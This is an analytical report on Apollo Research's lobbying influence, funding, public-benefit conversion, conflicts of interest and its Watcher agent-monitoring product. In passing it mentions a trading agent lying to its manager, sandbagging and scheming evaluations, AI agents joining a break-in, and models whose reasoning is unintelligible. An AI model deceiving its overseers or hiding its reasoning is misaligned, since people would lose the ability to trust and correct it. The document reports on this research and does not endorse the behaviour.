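One of the issues was how much noise car tyres may make. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all tyres (100 on the scale), while tyre and car manufacturers wanted no cut in the existing limits (0). The existing limits would have stayed without a new law, so the reversion point was also 0. The final limits ranged from 70 to 74 decibels depending on the tyre's width, which the official placed at 75 on the scale. The environmental groups' position was 100 points from the reversion point and 25 points from the outcome, so they gained 75 points, while the manufacturers lost 75.

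Across the whole sample, citizen groups, which campaign for causes unconnected with their members' jobs, gained ground in 65% of cases and lost it in 12%. Business gained in 39% and lost in 44%. Dür and colleagues' explanation is that the Commission mostly proposes new regulation, which citizen groups tend to support, and most proposals become law. Business usually defends the existing rules, so these laws tend to leave it further from what it wants.

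But the tyre manufacturers may have lobbied very well. If the limits would have reached 100 without their lobbying, it saved them 25 points, yet they still count as heavy losers. The result therefore doesn't show that corporate lobbying is ineffective. In a later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen make the more cautious claim that business is no more influential than other interests. Klüver found no significant difference between companies, trade associations and cause groups either.

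Business did better when Parliament had only a consultative role, scoring about +24 on average, compared with −3 when Parliament was a full co-legislator. Parliament did not vote on the Code of Practice, so this evidence suggests that companies had a better chance of softening the Code than a law.

Dür and colleagues report in a footnote that the number of employees, which they knew for just over half of the groups, had no significant effect on a group's success. That is good news for a governance team of three, but with a large qualification, because the officials named only groups that had played a prominent part. The many small groups that nobody noticed are missing from the data.

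### What expertise buys

According to the usual explanation, officials listen to lobbyists because they need to know whether a rule will work and who will resist it, but rarely have the staff to find out. Klüver cites a comparison in which the Commission had far fewer employees than the city of Rotterdam. Interest groups specialise in one subject and offer what they know in exchange for a hearing.

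Officials often can't check what lobbyists tell them, so they need lobbyists to have some reason to be truthful. Bernhagen (2012), in *When do politicians listen to lobbyists (and who benefits when they do)?*, tested a model of this problem on 28 British government proposals from 2001 to 2007. He found that dealings between lobbyists and policymakers depended mainly on how much a bad policy would harm the policymaker, and that this gave lobbyists strong incentives to give correct advice. A minister who would suffer badly from a mistake is presumably more likely to punish the lobbyist who caused it. Advice about dangerous AI models seems to fit, since an official who wrongly believes that a model is safe could suffer badly for it.

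*Speaking for the People?* (Flöthe, 2019) studied 380 groups and companies active on 50 issues in Britain, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Those that supplied expert information were more likely to succeed. Information about what the public wanted did not help and may have hurt their chances. This result favours Apollo, which runs experiments and does not represent voters.

In *Information or Context*, another study based on the interviews with Commission officials, Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall looked at how close each lobbyist's position was to the Commission's. They classed a department as "friendly" if it normally worked with that kind of group, as the environment department does with environmental campaigners. Technical knowledge brought lobbyists closer to the Commission's position if they faced a friendly department, but made no significant difference if they didn't. Facing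 a friendly department didn't help lobbyists who lacked technical knowledge.

Their list of friendly departments, which describes the Commission of 2008 to 2010, doesn't include Information Society and Media. That department was the forerunner of DG CONNECT, where the AI Office now sits. By that classification, nobody who lobbied it had the advantage of a friendly department. However, the AI Office has hired safety specialists and awarded a contract to a consortium of organisations much like Apollo, so its safety staff are probably a friendlier audience than the old department was.

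Other organisations also have expertise to offer. The officials whom Dür and colleagues interviewed rated the technical knowledge of both the typical business lobbyist and the typical citizen group as "high". AI companies also know their own unreleased models better than any outsider can. In May 2026 the commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said that Anthropic had briefed Commission representatives on the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic*. Apollo could not have given that briefing without Anthropic's cooperation, but it can offer a second opinion from people who did not build the model.

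### Allies and public attention

Hanegraaff and Pritoni (2019) studied about 3,000 interest groups in six European countries and at EU level, and found that groups worried about their influence or survival were more likely to join forces. They call coalition building a "weapon of the weak". *Lobbying makes strange bedfellows* (2018) reports that non-governmental organisations which depend less on their members' support are strongly inclined to enter coalitions. Apollo has no membership to consult, so it can work with an AI company on one project and argue for tighter rules on that company in another.

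By Klüver's definition, Apollo belonged to a coalition on the Code, whether or not it organised one. The coalition included everyone who wanted outside testing of models, such as Partnership on AI. Microsoft and several trade associations were on the opposing side. Mandatory outside testing survived, with exceptions, but a researcher using Klüver's method would credit that to the whole coalition and could not isolate Apollo's contribution.

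Having more allies may not always help, either. Dür and colleagues found that having more groups on the same side was, if anything, associated with slightly less success, though this did not hold in all their calculations. The two studies are compatible if success depends on how much useful information the allies bring, since ten organisations that sign the same letter give an official little more information than one does.

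Public attention seems to matter mainly when it comes with open disagreement. On average, business lost when interest groups' positions were far apart and gained when they mostly agreed. The number of newspaper reports had no measurable effect. Headlines about a lying chatbot may therefore help Apollo less than a public dispute in which companies have to defend a position. The Code's technical clauses attracted little such dispute outside specialist circles, but the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 attracted a great deal, which should help anyone who wants stricter rules.

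### The companies' budgets

Technology companies spend more on lobbying the EU than any other industry. LobbyControl (2026), a German organisation that campaigns against excessive corporate influence, counted 173 companies and trade associations that each declared at least €1 million a year. Together they spent €381.75 million. A year earlier, the equivalent count by LobbyControl and its partner Corporate Europe Observatory was €343 million from 162 companies and associations, according to Euronews (2025), with Meta and Microsoft among the biggest spenders. *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say (2026)*, a news report on the newer count, breaks it down by industry:

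| Industry | Declared by its biggest EU lobbyists, per year |
|---|---|
| Technology | €73 million |
| Finance | €66.7 million |
| Energy | about €52 million |
| Chemicals and agribusiness | €46.5 million |

Both campaign groups want to reduce corporate lobbying, but they took the amounts from the companies' own entries in the EU Transparency Register. They used their database, LobbyFacts, where they warn that the entries may not have been verified. The €73 million leaves out everyone who declares less than €1 million, so the full total is higher. It also covers lobbying on every subject, from privacy to competition law, and does not show how much was spent on the AI Act or the Code.

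### Apollo in the register

The same register records a meeting on 19 April 2024 between Apollo and the staff of Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner responsible for competition and digital policy. The Commission's papers on the meeting are public because of a mix-up. Pia Eberhardt of the German campaign group Finanzwende asked the Commission for its files on a meeting with Apollo Global Management, an American investment firm. Officials replied that Vestager's staff had met "Apollo Research AI ltd", and Eberhardt asked for those files instead (Eberhardt, 2025, *Lobby meeting with Apollo*).

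The Commission released Apollo's request for the meeting, the minutes and some follow-up correspondence, which came with the paper on Apollo's best-known experiment, in which a trading agent lied to its manager. Apollo asked for the meeting and its research was part of the exchange, much as the theory of information for access would predict. The meeting came too late to influence the main text of the AI Act.

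Larger companies reach more senior people. *Meetings with Mistral AI*, a similar request by a member of the public, Pouré, lists three in-person meetings between the French AI company and a commissioner in 2025.

The released correspondence doesn't show Apollo's declared lobbying budget or how many lobbyists it registers, but the budget can't be large. If each of its three governance staff cost €150,000 a year and did nothing but lobby the EU, Apollo would spend €450,000, or about 0.6% of the technology companies' total. The real proportion must be lower, because the team also works on Britain and the United States and spends much of its time on research.

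### The argument over philanthropic money

Lobbying budgets leave out money that influences policy by funding research. Critics of AI-safety groups in London and Brussels often say that a few rich donors have turned the risks they worry about into government priorities, at the expense of more immediate harms such as discrimination. Apollo is an obvious target for this criticism because Open Philanthropy gave it about $3.7 million through a start-up grant and the later *Apollo Research General Support*, and placed both grants within its focus on potential risks from advanced AI.

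The change in British policy gives the critics some support. According to Ritchie and colleagues, concern about catastrophic risks began to spread in Britain around 2012, but the debate on regulation remained focused on bias and discrimination. In 2018 a House of Lords committee thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. Five years later the government had a taskforce working on loss of control. Apollo was a partner, and the head of the taskforce had signed the open letter calling for a pause. In Brussels, the drafters of the Code kept loss of control on the list of risks that companies must assess and took large-scale illegal discrimination off it.

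Ritchie and colleagues attribute the change in Britain largely to ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022 and made the light-touch approach look inadequate. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which belongs to the same field as the groups under criticism, but the timing supports their explanation. ChatGPT's release explains why ministers suddenly wanted advice on powerful models, but not whose advice they took. Donors had already helped to ensure that specialists in catastrophic risk were available to advise them.

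The safety groups' best reply is that the companies have far more money. The technology industry's declared spending on EU lobbying for one year is roughly twenty times the two grants, which had to pay for Apollo's research as well as its policy work. LobbyControl, which has no stake in AI safety, lists looser AI guardrails among the results of corporate lobbying. This reply is a good answer to the claim that philanthropists have bought control of AI policy, but a weaker one to the complaint about priorities, because researchers on discrimination also lack the companies' budgets and compete with safety researchers for the same officials' attention.

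### What the studies predict for Apollo

The research identifies several conditions that help an outsider, and Apollo meets some of them.

| Condition | Apollo's position |
|---|---|
| Expert information | Strong on deception, though companies know more about their own models |
| Officials who share its concerns | AISI, and probably the AI Office's safety staff |
| Allies who supply information | Yes, on outside testing |
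| Economic power | None to speak of |
| Public support it can mobilise | None, since it has no members |
| Organisation at European level | Limited, with its roots in London |

The last condition has a modest effect. In Klüver's data, groups with members or offices in several EU countries had 25% better odds while the Commission was drafting, but no advantage afterwards.

It is harder to say which type of group Apollo is. Dür and colleagues would probably have put the nonprofit Apollo under "other", with think tanks and professional bodies. Other things being equal, these scored about 13 points below citizen groups, and business scored about 20 below. Apollo has been a company since January 2026, which might put it with business, the lowest-scoring group. But business scored badly because it usually opposes new rules. Apollo resembles a citizen group in wanting more rules, and it sells the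 evaluations they could require.

Together, the studies suggest that Apollo's advice should have a small effect that depends heavily on circumstances. In the study of friendly departments, one step up a five-step scale of technical knowledge brought a lobbyist's whole side about seven points closer to the Commission on the 100-point scale. Apollo should have the most influence on technical details, while officials are still drafting, and when a larger coalition already wants roughly the same thing. It should have little effect on whether a government legislates at all, because economic interests and public opinion matter more to that decision. The record in Brussels and London fits this fairly well, since the Code has a clause on sandbagging and Britain still has no frontier-AI law.

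The prediction is less reliable than it looks from the numbers, because Apollo does things that most lobbyists don't. It runs the experiments it cites, has built tests for AISI under contract and evaluates models for the companies that officials want to regulate. These roles give it chances to influence how officials test a model, a kind of influence that none of the large studies measured. Those studies covered the passage of EU laws and similar government policies, whereas Apollo has worked mostly on a voluntary code, standards and testing methods.

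The studies also start from disagreements. Dür and colleagues asked officials to name the issues on which outside groups had disagreed, and left out any influence on the agenda before the Commission made its proposal. If a specialist points out a problem that nobody else has noticed, and officials add a clause that nobody opposes, that clause does not appear in the data. This is the kind of influence that a few people with unusual expertise are most likely to have.

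## Apollo's funding, customers and independence

Apollo relied on donors for its first two and a half years, with some income from contracts. In 2026 it took on investors and began to sell software. Scarce donations had limited how much policy work it could do, and its commercial income now gives it a stake in the rules it advises on.

### Nine months of money

By May 2024, Apollo Research had received money from seven philanthropic sources and won two commercial contracts. Its leaders had spent far more time on fundraising than they expected, which left less time for other work. They could not make job offers quickly or with certainty, or match the salaries candidates wanted, and some candidates went to industry instead.

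Apollo's position had improved somewhat by December. It had hired its first choice for each of five posts, and it reported having enough money, on average, to operate for nine months. It aimed never to fall below six. But fundraising still took up a lot of its leaders' time, and it still considered its salaries uncompetitive and was looking for donors who would regularly commit seven-figure sums.

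Drafting the EU Code took from autumn 2024 to July 2025, about as long as Apollo's nine-month runway, and European standards take years. Apollo took part in both processes without knowing whether it could pay its staff to the end of either. Many small charities operate this way, and foundations often renew their grants, but nine months of funding is a poor basis for hiring a lawyer or standards specialist who may need a year to learn the subject. Apollo does not name any policy project that it abandoned for lack of money, so the harm to its advice can only be inferred.

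### Customers and partners

Apollo also worked with AI companies. In its first year it tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers retrain a model for their own purposes, before OpenAI released it. It also advised an unnamed company on the part of its safety framework that deals with deception. By the end of 2024 Apollo was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was starting partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. It had income from AI companies and governments, including the AISI contract, but its reports don't show how much came from each source.

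Two months after Apollo announced its partnership with Microsoft, Microsoft was asking the German government to help soften the Code's rules on outside evaluators. There is no sign that Apollo changed its position to suit Microsoft, though Apollo's comments on the Code's drafts are not public.

Charitable funding can also create conflicts. In 2024 a large donor commissioned Apollo to design a programme to support interpretability research. Apollo thought the field needed an organisation outside the AI companies, and wrote in its December report that it would like to become that organisation.

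### The public benefit corporation

On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced its conversion to a public benefit corporation. It explained that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. Apollo expects safety for the most advanced AI systems to become a large market and intends to "build out and shape this market".

The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, an early sale of shares to outside investors. Nine other investors took part, including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo raised the money, an undisclosed amount, to develop products, while donors still pay for part of its governance work and some of its research. This gives the governance team some protection from commercial pressure because its salaries don't depend entirely on sales, but the team works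 for the same chief executive as the people selling the product.

Apollo also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put Apollo's mission ahead of other considerations, such as profit. The board had three seats in January, so one director in three had this mandate. That share would fall to one in five if the board grew to five seats, and return to one in three at six. A mission director can object and can tip a close vote, but the other directors can outvote the mission directors. Apollo has not explained in its announcement who can dismiss a mission director, or whether one can veto a decision.

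The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster. He told American senators that he left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), so he is unlikely to be lenient with AI companies. But he is less of an outsider at Apollo, which he had officially advised since at least April 2024.

The original nonprofit's future is unsettled. Apollo's company hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property, then bought it at the assessed price. That procedure was sensible, but the price is unpublished, so outsiders can't judge whether it was fair to the nonprofit. Apollo had told foundations that it might convert from a nonprofit, and raised the possibility publicly in 2023.

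In January, Apollo had not decided how the nonprofit would continue. It promised only that the remaining funds would serve the nonprofit's mission, for instance by supporting the field of evaluations or work on loss of control. The company works in both areas and would be an obvious recipient, so it matters who controls the money. Apollo's company update four months later does not mention the nonprofit.

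### Watcher

Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write code. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) compares it to the software that companies use to manage staff devices and detect intruders on them. The customer's security team sets firm limits on what agents may do, and the customer's engineers configure the rest. One part, Live, checks actions as they happen and can block an agent or steer it back to its task. The other, Analyze, lets the customer study past and current runs and find out why an agent failed.

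Live should stop an agent that is about to paste a password into a public file, and if the password gets out anyway, Analyze should help the customer work out how. Apollo's monitoring team uses what it learns from real deployments in its research, and intends to publish findings that AI companies can use in their own monitors. The product could therefore improve Apollo's advice to government officials, who have very little evidence about how agents behave in ordinary use.

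### Advice that could bring in customers

On 30 September 2026 Hobbhahn testified to a US Senate subcommittee. He recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, preserving people's ability to inspect models' reasoning, and stronger monitoring during training, testing and deployment (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Apollo sells evaluations and monitoring. Its website carries Hobbhahn's own account of the testimony (Hobbhahn, 2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*) under a site-wide banner inviting visitors to "Try Watcher".

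Apollo has the same conflict of interest in Europe. A stricter reading of the Code's rule on outside evaluators would bring more business to Apollo, one of the few organisations with long experience of testing for scheming. The Code does not require anyone to buy a product like Watcher, but any government that demands closer monitoring of agents will enlarge the market for such products.

Apollo held these views before it had much to gain from them. Its founders wanted outside audits in 2023, when they had no customers, and Apollo recommended monitoring models' reasoning in December 2024, more than a year before it announced a monitoring product. The product therefore seems to have grown out of the advice, which is reassuring about Apollo's motives up to 2026 but less reassuring about its motives in future. If companies could get most of the benefit from free monitoring tools, or by keeping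 agents away from sensitive systems, Apollo would now have a financial reason to be slow to point this out.

Apollo also needs the companies' permission to do its best work. It could read o3's hidden reasoning only because OpenAI allowed it to. An evaluator knows that it will want access to the next model too, so a company can benefit from this dependence without making threats.

There is some evidence that Apollo resists this pressure. It published unflattering results about o1, and Hobbhahn said publicly that he could no longer trust the numbers for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the companies' promises to admit embedded evaluators "may not amount to much" if those evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. But outsiders see only the criticism that Apollo chose to publish and was free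 to publish.

Apollo has been open about its own interest in embedded evaluation. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it called for evaluators with the same access as employees and disclosed that it had been taking steps to become one. Its trial at OpenAI followed in November.

### The rules of November 2025

Two months before the conversion, Apollo published part of its internal policy on conflicts of interest, in Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, and sets four limits:

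- It refuses work if the payment depends on the result.
- It refuses other grants or investments from organisations whose models it tests or expects to test.
- Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation stays out of Apollo's evaluation of it.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

The ban on investments is the strongest of these, and goes further than some of the field's standards. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) covers one such standard, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. It requires evaluators to disclose a stake held by a competitor of the company they assess, but Bak-Coleman found that it does not expressly bar that competitor from controlling them. His example is the research company Goodfire, which took money from Anthropic in 2025 and became an embedded assessor at OpenAI in November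 2026. Apollo's rule would bar Apollo from taking investment from Anthropic while testing Anthropic's models.

The ban on payment by result is necessary, but a customer that dislikes a fair report can still pay for it in full and hire somebody else next time. It is also unclear whether a job offer counts as a "financial interest" under the recusal rule. Bak-Coleman criticises the Forum's standard for covering only current employment, when the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. This matters at Apollo because staff have left for industry. Apollo's full policy may be stricter than the published part.

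Apollo's rules have a larger gap concerning its software, Watcher. They bar grants and investments from a company Apollo evaluates, but they don't bar that company from becoming a large software customer. In September 2026 more than 100 people, including Kokotajlo, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for embedded evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess. Apollo is seeking customers at the forefront of developing or using AI agents, a description that fits OpenAI well. If OpenAI bought Watcher on a large scale while Apollo's evaluators worked inside it, Apollo would comply with its own published rules but break the condition that its mission director endorsed. Neither company has announced such a sale.

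The rules also do not deal directly with policy advice. Apollo promises to communicate its findings accurately to governments and to base its proposals on evidence, but not to tell officials which proposals would increase its sales or which companies are its customers. Officials can still use the advice, but may want a second opinion on who should have to buy evaluations.

### Other ways to pay for testing

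METR, the American evaluator, avoids some of these problems by taking no money from AI companies. It is funded by donations and refuses any from employees of frontier AI companies. But the companies give it large amounts of free model use, which subsidises its research, and it depends on them for access, as Apollo does.

The nonprofit evaluator Transluce allows payment from AI developers, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* requires it to publish the proportion of its revenue that comes from them and their employees. In 2025, 6% of its revenue came from donations by OpenAI employees and 32% from donations by Anthropic employees. It received nothing directly from the companies.

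| | Apollo | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from AI companies for testing | Generally asks for a market price | Accepts none | Allowed if disclosed; none so far |
| Donations from AI companies' staff | No published rule | Refuses them from frontier companies | Accepts and discloses them |
| Free use of models or computing power | No published rule | Accepts it | Allowed if disclosed |
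| Share of income from AI companies | No published commitment to disclose | None, apart from free model use | Published every year |

METR's rule best prevents conflicts of interest over payment, but it requires generous donors, whom Apollo spent two years trying to find. Donors can also bring conflicts. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies while funding charities that support supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He also points out that METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 involved an evaluator who was discussing a job with the company.

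By that standard, hardly any experienced evaluator is fully independent, and a government that excluded all the others would have few people left to consult. Charging customers also has an advantage, because testing can then grow with demand instead of with donors' interest. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the law requires those audits and regulators can punish bad ones. Far fewer such rules apply to AI evaluation. The safest arrangement for a regulator is to choose and pay the evaluator itself, as the AI Office does with its contractors.

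Apollo could easily adopt Transluce's approach. Publishing the share of its income that comes from each large AI company would let officials see how much Apollo depends on these companies, though it would not end that dependence.

### Towards Washington

Apollo's interest in the United States dates back to at least its first year, when its staff visited Washington to meet congressional aides, the Commerce Department and the American AI safety institute. In comments to NIST, the US standards body, Apollo described itself as an "AI evaluations start-up", though it was still a nonprofit. It planned to give more staff time to Britain and the United States in 2025.

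By May 2026 the American side was growing faster. Apollo had three people in a new San Francisco office and wanted more than ten by the end of the year. It also announced a Washington office for June, citing "significantly increased US government interest". That office would work on what scheming, loss of control and internal deployment mean for government purchasing and national security. Matteo Pistillo, one of the three governance staff, wrote the legal memorandum on the AI Act and also appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*.

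The Senate hearing in September was a sign of Apollo's prominence. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) lists Hobbhahn as a witness alongside METR's president, Chris Painter. The subcommittee's chairman said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation. Painter described how about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. When a senator asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." He was referring to an OpenAI model whose reasoning researchers had found partly unintelligible the year before. Such evidence depends on access to hidden reasoning, so Apollo's closeness to OpenAI makes it both better informed and less independent as a witness.

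Kokotajlo, one of Apollo's directors, testified at the same hearing as Apollo's chief executive, but for his own organisation, the AI Futures Project. The two were therefore not entirely separate sources for the senators.

### What remains for Brussels and London

Apollo still works on Europe. Pistillo's chapter on the AI Act and the argument for white-box access both date from 2026, and in May Apollo was hiring researchers and product staff in London. If the Washington office persuades American officials to support outside testing, AISI could benefit too, since its access to new models depends partly on the White House.

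But a governance team of three is very small for three capitals. If its members did no research and divided their time equally, each capital would get the equivalent of one person. Apollo also planned to give "significant attention" during the rest of 2026 to automated AI research and the point at which people hand major decisions to AI systems. It expected to hire more policy and national security staff late in the year, which would ease the workload, but did not say where they would work.

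The timing is unfortunate for Brussels because the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, two months after the planned opening in Washington, and is now starting to decide what the Code's vague wording requires. An adviser who knows both the drafts and the experiments would be especially useful at this stage. Apollo's researchers have also made evaluations second to studying how scheming arises, so they may have fewer new tests to offer AISI and the AI Office.

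The AI Office can get help from organisations other than Apollo. METR has a small paid contract to advise it on methods for assessing loss of control, which is Apollo's speciality. Apollo could still compete for such work, but its investors paid for product development, so it would probably need a donor to fund another policy post in Brussels or London.
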